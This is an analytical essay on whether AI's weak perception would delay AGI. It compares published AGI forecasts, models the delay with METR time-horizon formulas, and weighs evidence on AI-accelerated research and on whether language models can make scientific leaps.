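Most surveys don't ask people for their reasons, but Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition of AGI under which GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, has given his. In their October 2025 essay, he and Hiscott went through the abilities that GPT-5 lacked and judged how much work each would need. They used three grades: business-as-usual research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and a shift that reshapes the field, as the transformer (the network design behind LLMs) did.

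Khoja and Hiscott put nearly everything in the lowest grade. They expected ordinary engineering to fix visual reasoning, because scores were already rising quickly, and thought hearing mainly needed more attention and better recordings. The exception was continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience after training, which they thought would take a breakthrough, though probably not a shift in the whole field.

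Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

This forecast requires good perception. A model must score above 95%, which means losing fewer than five points. GPT-5 lost six on vision alone, so a model with the same vision score and full marks on everything else would get 94% and fall short. Khoja's date already includes the years he thinks it will take to fix machine vision.

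He could still be wrong about how hard the problem is. The doubt is about physical intuition, where 2025 models did little better than chance and LeCun thinks a more fundamental advance may be needed. Khoja and Hiscott answer that general progress tends to improve many abilities at once, so it "would not surprise" them if ordinary engineering led to large gains here too. That is a reasonable guess, but they offer less evidence for it than they do for visual reasoning, where they had scores from successive models.

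Later results partly fit their view of sight. With help from programming tools, the best models have nearly caught up with adults on BabyVision, but even the best one got nearly half the questions wrong in the test of judging whether a car would fit between two others. Someone who thinks physical intuition needs a new method should move Khoja's dates later. Khoja could reply that his definition omits touch and movement, so Brooks's evidence about robot hands is irrelevant to it.

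### The forecasts side by side

Some forecasters leave perception out. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes quarterly timelines, predicts when AI will be able to take over the coding at an AI company. A system can do that with little or no sight, so the forecast needs no correction for missing perception unless someone uses it as a date for AI that can do everything.

Other forecasters don't define what they are predicting. The last prediction for the next twelve months in the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, is "AGI 2027". Lee complains that without a definition, nobody will be able to mark it right or wrong. The complaint has some merit because Benaich does grade his predictions, and he counted two of last year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Without a definition, readers also can't tell whether the AGI he predicts would be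 able to see.

The remaining forecasts are not in the order we would expect if missing perception delayed AI. The expert panel's definition of AGI does not require hands, and the panel's median forecast is 2050. The Metaculus definition requires a robot that can build a model car, yet the median there is twenty years earlier. The dates evidently depend more on who is forecasting and how high they set the standard for mental work than on which senses the system must have.

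| Forecast | Senses and physical skills required | Median, or nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Sight, movement and hand-eye coordination | Hardware before 2030, the last human skills by about 2048 |
| Cotra, 2020 | None specified, though the brain's computing for the senses is in the lifetime anchor | About 2050, moved to about 2040 in 2022 |
| AI Impacts, published 2024: every task | All that any human task needs, including touch | 2047 |
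| AI Impacts, published 2024: every occupation | All that any human job needs, including touch | 2110 |
| Khoja, October 2025 | Sight and hearing | End of 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, June 2026 | Whatever non-physical jobs need, mostly sight and hearing | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus, October 2026: weakly general AI | Sight, for exam pages and a video game | September 2027 |
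| Metaculus, October 2026: first general AI system | Sight, hearing and the manual skill to build a model car | November 2030 |
| *State of AI Report 2026* | Not defined | 2027 |

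## How much delay would missing perception cause?

If AGI needs perception, current AI perceives badly, and forecasters haven't allowed for this, then the delay depends on how far perception trails the rest of AI and how quickly perception improves. METR's time horizons give a rough way to calculate the delay.

### From a gap to a delay

Let G be how many times shorter the horizon of the lagging skill is, and d its doubling time. The lagging skill needs log₂(G) doublings to reach the level where the leading skill is today. If both improve at the same rate, it trails by:

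lag = log₂(G) × d

The gap of 40 to 100 that METR found for visual computer use in 2025 is between 5.3 and 6.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | Gap of 40 | Gap of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (recent software trend) | 21 months | 27 months |
| 7 months (software, 2019 to 2024) | 37 months | 47 months |
| 20 months (Tesla's self-driving software) | 8.9 years | 11.1 years |

The delay depends much more on the rate of improvement than on the size of the gap. With a doubling time of four months, even a 1,000-fold gap would close in about 40 months. If the doubling time were 20 months, closing any gap would take five times as long. Evidence that models see very badly is therefore little help in estimating the delay without evidence of how fast they are improving.

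If the rates differ, the lag also depends on how far both skills still have to go. Let R be how many times longer the leading skill's horizon has to become before it is good enough for AGI, and suppose the lagging skill has to reach the same horizon. With doubling times of d₁ for the leading skill and d₂ for the lagging one:

delay = log₂(G) × d₂ + log₂(R) × (d₂ − d₁)

Suppose AGI needs a horizon of a working month, about 160 hours, and software has reached 16 hours. R is then 10, which is 3.3 doublings. If the software horizon doubles every 4 months and the perception horizon every 20, the second term adds 53 months, and the total delay is 13 to 15.5 years. If the perception horizon instead doubles every 3 months, it grows faster than the software horizon, and the delay is 13 to 17 months.

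### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that both skills keep improving exponentially at a steady rate. METR suggested in 2025 that even areas where AI could replace people only for seconds or minutes might reach horizons of days to weeks within five years. Going from one minute to a 40-hour week takes about 11 doublings, so the horizon would have to double every five or six months. At the self-driving rate, the same increase would take almost 19 years.

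Also, the gap was measured for computer use, while the slow rate was measured for Tesla's cars, and nobody has measured either for robot hands. Simulated humanoids have recently improved much faster than the cars did, though this is based on a single new test.

The formula also assumes that perception is the last part of AGI to arrive. If lasting memory takes three years longer than software skills, for example, missing perception adds only the delay beyond those three years. METR similarly says that the date of automation will probably depend on the last skills AI acquires.

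A month-long horizon, or about 160 working hours, seems a reasonable order of magnitude to require for physical work, even though a job like washing up takes only half an hour. A horizon is the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time, and few people would keep a robot that failed at half its jobs. On METR's usual curve, succeeding at half-hour jobs 99% of the time requires a horizon of about 100 hours, though that is a long extrapolation.

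### Letting AI do the research

The main objection to these figures is that they depend on research continuing at its present pace. An AI that is excellent at code and text but sees poorly might still be able to do the research needed to improve machine vision.

The best-known forecast built on this idea is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. A fictional company, OpenBrain, focuses on making AI good at AI research. By March 2027 it has a system that programs better than any person. It runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times their speed. OpenBrain's algorithms improve only about four times as fast, because experiments take time and the system is weaker at deciding which ones to run. The company uses the extra programming to build training exercises for the system's weak skills, and by the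 end of 2027 AI outperforms people at every task.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the calculation behind this. It estimates how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, then divides that time by how much AI would speed them up.

| Milestone | Median date | Speed of software research compared with people alone | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
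|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 times | |

The 19 years in the second row shrink to four months because the speed-up grows from 25 to 250 along the way.

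The forecast has no separate row for perception. Kokotajlo and Lifland define superintelligence as being vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. They expect much of an AI's research skill to carry over to other fields, so they treat the step from AI research to all cognitive tasks as fairly small, about half the size of the jump between the second and third milestones. If the system still sees badly when it reaches that step, it has to learn to see within it. Someone who thinks missing perception would delay strong AI should, it seems, disagree with the forecast here. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that the whole forecast relies heavily on intuition, and their 80% range for human research time in the last row is 2.4 years to a million years.

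The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's earlier model did, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before then.

A small extension of the formula shows what research automation could do to a lag in perception. Suppose the rest of AI is ready and makes research m times faster, but a share s of the remaining work runs at its old speed because it happens in the physical world. The delay becomes:

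new delay = old delay × (s + (1 − s)/m)

If AI speeds up the work fivefold and none of it is physical, a two-year delay falls to about five months. If half the work is physical and does not speed up, the delay falls only to about 14 months, and a 25-fold speed-up would save about two months more. Once AI is fast, the delay depends more on how much of the work is physical than on further increases in speed.

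### How much faster is research now?

AI companies already use their models heavily in research, but much of the evidence on how much this helps comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says people remain central to the work.

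Anthropic's published estimates were modest until recently. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. This was not enough to establish that progress had doubled.

An outside assessment by METR has since found a larger effect. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports its finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause this. Employees who used the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The difference between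 12 and 1.9 fits the pattern in *AI 2027*, where much faster work on some tasks gives a much smaller speed-up overall. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them, which would explain some of the difference.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

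People close to the evidence also read it differently. Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In the papers for its stock market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but wasn't part of this project, thinks the company has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In reply to METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI is speeding up research but that it's hard to say by how much (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

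It seems reasonable to assume that Anthropic's models roughly double the speed of work on well-defined tasks. If research on perception sped up by the same factor, a two-year lag would shrink to about one year.

### Would the speed-up reach perception?

Most of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it might not apply to abilities that depend on perception. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Better algorithms help an AI find further improvements, and this loop can continue even if its broad capabilities hardly improve. The paper gives a shortage of data as one reason that could happen. It doesn't use perception as an example, but touch would fit well, since better algorithms don't supply recordings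 of what a hand feels.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. In their model, this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, which compounds over ten points to a factor of about 2.4, compared with the required factor of about 4. The calculation dates from September, before METR's assessment, and they think the gain per point has been rising.

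This is good evidence that an intelligence explosion is not already under way, but weaker evidence that perception will stay behind. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of research, which would halve the lag.

Physical work is harder to speed up. A training program can run faster on more chips, but a robot takes the same time to pick up a cup however good the program is. Using more robots helps somewhat, but in Nvidia's ENPIRE system, eight robots sharing their work made training only two and a half times as fast.

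Kokotajlo and Lifland account for a similar problem with computing power. If researchers worked 30 times faster with the same chips, each would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. Drawing on informal surveys, they estimate this would cut the gain from 30 times to about 7 times. Nobody seems to have made the same estimate for robots.

How much the physical work matters depends on how much data a robot needs. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot needs 100 million hours of touch recordings to learn to use its hands well. Ten thousand robots working 20 hours a day would take 500 days to record them, not counting the time to build the robots. If a better method needed only the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake, the recording would take under two hours. Robots may need more than that because a child starts with an evolved brain, but after training on video,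 V-JEPA 2 needed even less robot data for simple tasks.

AI can't make a robot record an hour of data any faster, but it may find methods that need far fewer hours. Companies can also spend the revenue from more capable AI on robots and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model too, though they expect economic loops to work more slowly.

### Can an AI without senses invent the method?

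If perception needs a new idea, as LeCun believes, AI systems doing the research would have to come up with it. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind doubts that language models can. If he is right, relying on AI to solve perception could be circular, because an AI might need physical intuition to discover how to give it to machines.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, starts from a letter in which Einstein sketched how science works. A scientist has experiences, makes an intuitive jump to a set of axioms, and then deduces consequences to compare with experience. Zahavy matches these steps to three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Peirce distinguished. Induction infers a general rule from many cases, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering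 deduction, but can't make Einstein's jump, which he identifies with abduction.

His test case is general relativity. When Einstein began, Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every observation. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, so induction wouldn't have led it to a new theory. Deduction couldn't have produced the theory either, because it needs axioms to start from.

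Einstein imagined what a body would feel to arrive at his axiom that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Someone falling from a roof feels no gravity, and someone in a lift accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. Zahavy thinks a model that has only read about falling can't reach an axiom this way. He proposes giving AI a world model in which it can act, so that it could cut the lift's cable and see what happens instead of only watching videos of lifts. The Chinese site IT之家 has linked his paper to LeCun's argument about text.

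Zahavy concedes that a modern language model given Einstein's physical assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity. He also thinks an AI could notice the conflict that prompted Einstein's work, between Newton's physics and the theory of light.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, dispute the link between the jump and the body. Their example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts. Classical theory implied that a hot object should give off infinite energy, and they argue that Planck resolved this contradiction without imagining any bodily experience. Their history is slightly oversimplified, since Planck also had new measurements to explain, but fitting a formula to measurements doesn't require a body either. They still think current language models can't jump, because being wrong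 has no consequences for a model and so nothing forces it to give up a bad theory.

They also report an objection from a researcher named Zheng-Xin that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction from quantum theory. This shows that the equations can be derived without the lift thought experiment. It is weaker evidence that anyone would have found them that way first, because Feynman already knew the equations he was trying to derive.

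*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) describes a possible counterexample from AI. A multimodal model looked at a diagram from gravitational-wave research, proposed that its central mathematical structure was equivalent to one that cosmologists use to map mass in the universe, and then checked the idea. Farmer claims only that a body isn't necessary for every such leap, and doesn't take one case as proof of general creativity. The model was working from a picture, so the case is stronger evidence against needing a body than against needing sight.

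Systematic tests of the claim have only begun. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides the jump into four steps and tests the first two, which are abandoning the usual answer when the stated conditions rule it out and giving a correct one instead. Several models can do both, but they were given the conditions, and Einstein had to come up with them himself. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) treats Zahavy's limit as an open question, because laboratories have confirmed some predictions of hypotheses that an AI system called Co-Scientist proposed.

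### What mathematics shows

Mathematics is the obvious place to look for discoveries by systems without bodies. By the time Zahavy wrote, language models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a system called Aristotle had produced verified solutions to open research questions. These results should have been very hard to achieve if every discovery needed physical intuition.

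Zahavy can accept these results without changing his mind, because he counts proof as deduction. A machine that proves an open conjecture hasn't necessarily jumped. A better test would be whether an AI can introduce a new concept that mathematicians go on to use. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) takes up his question of where new rules come from and argues that none of induction, deduction and abduction can account for new mathematical content on its own.

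But in his conclusion, Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, and says that in mathematics and computer science the "experience" behind a jump can come from abstract structures. Research on machine perception is mostly computer science. Someone designing a better way to learn from video works with algorithms and test scores, and can run an experiment without picturing a falling lift. So by Zahavy's own account, a lack of physical intuition needn't prevent an AI from improving machine vision. The AI might still lack creativity, but that would be a separate obstacle from missing perception.

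Better perception may not require a breakthrough as large as Einstein's. The advance in object recognition around 2012 didn't, and AI that is good at engineering and running many experiments could help a great deal with similar advances.

### Three cases

The table applies the formula to three cases, with gaps of 40 to 100 and a working month as the target. The last two columns assume that AI makes research five times faster once its other skills are ready, as in the first row of Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. This speedup is well above any that METR has measured.

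| Case | Delay at a steady pace | Half the work is physical | A tenth of the work is physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception not required | None | None | None |
| Required and catching up | 13 to 27 months | 8 to 16 months | 4 to 7 months |
| Required and slow | 13 to 15.5 years | 8 to 9 years | About 4 years |

In the first case, AGI means an AI that can do mental work with the senses it already has, so slow progress in robotics doesn't delay it.

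The second case fits an AI that has to do a remote worker's job. The upper figure applies if perception improves only as fast as software, as computer use roughly has, and the lower figure applies if it doubles every three months. Little of this work is physical, since a model can practise on screens as fast as computers allow. The last column therefore seems the most relevant if research does speed up that much. Most AGI forecasts are uncertain by far more than two years, so a delay of this size would be hard to notice in them.

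The third case applies if the definition of strong AI requires hands, as Wozniak's coffee test does, and robots improve as slowly as Tesla's software did. Only this case produces the long delay people usually have in mind when they say AI lacks senses. The physical share of the work also matters most here, and nobody knows how large it is. If robots need huge amounts of touch data, even very fast AI researchers would spend years waiting for it, but if robots can learn mostly from video and simulation, the same starting gap could close in about four years.
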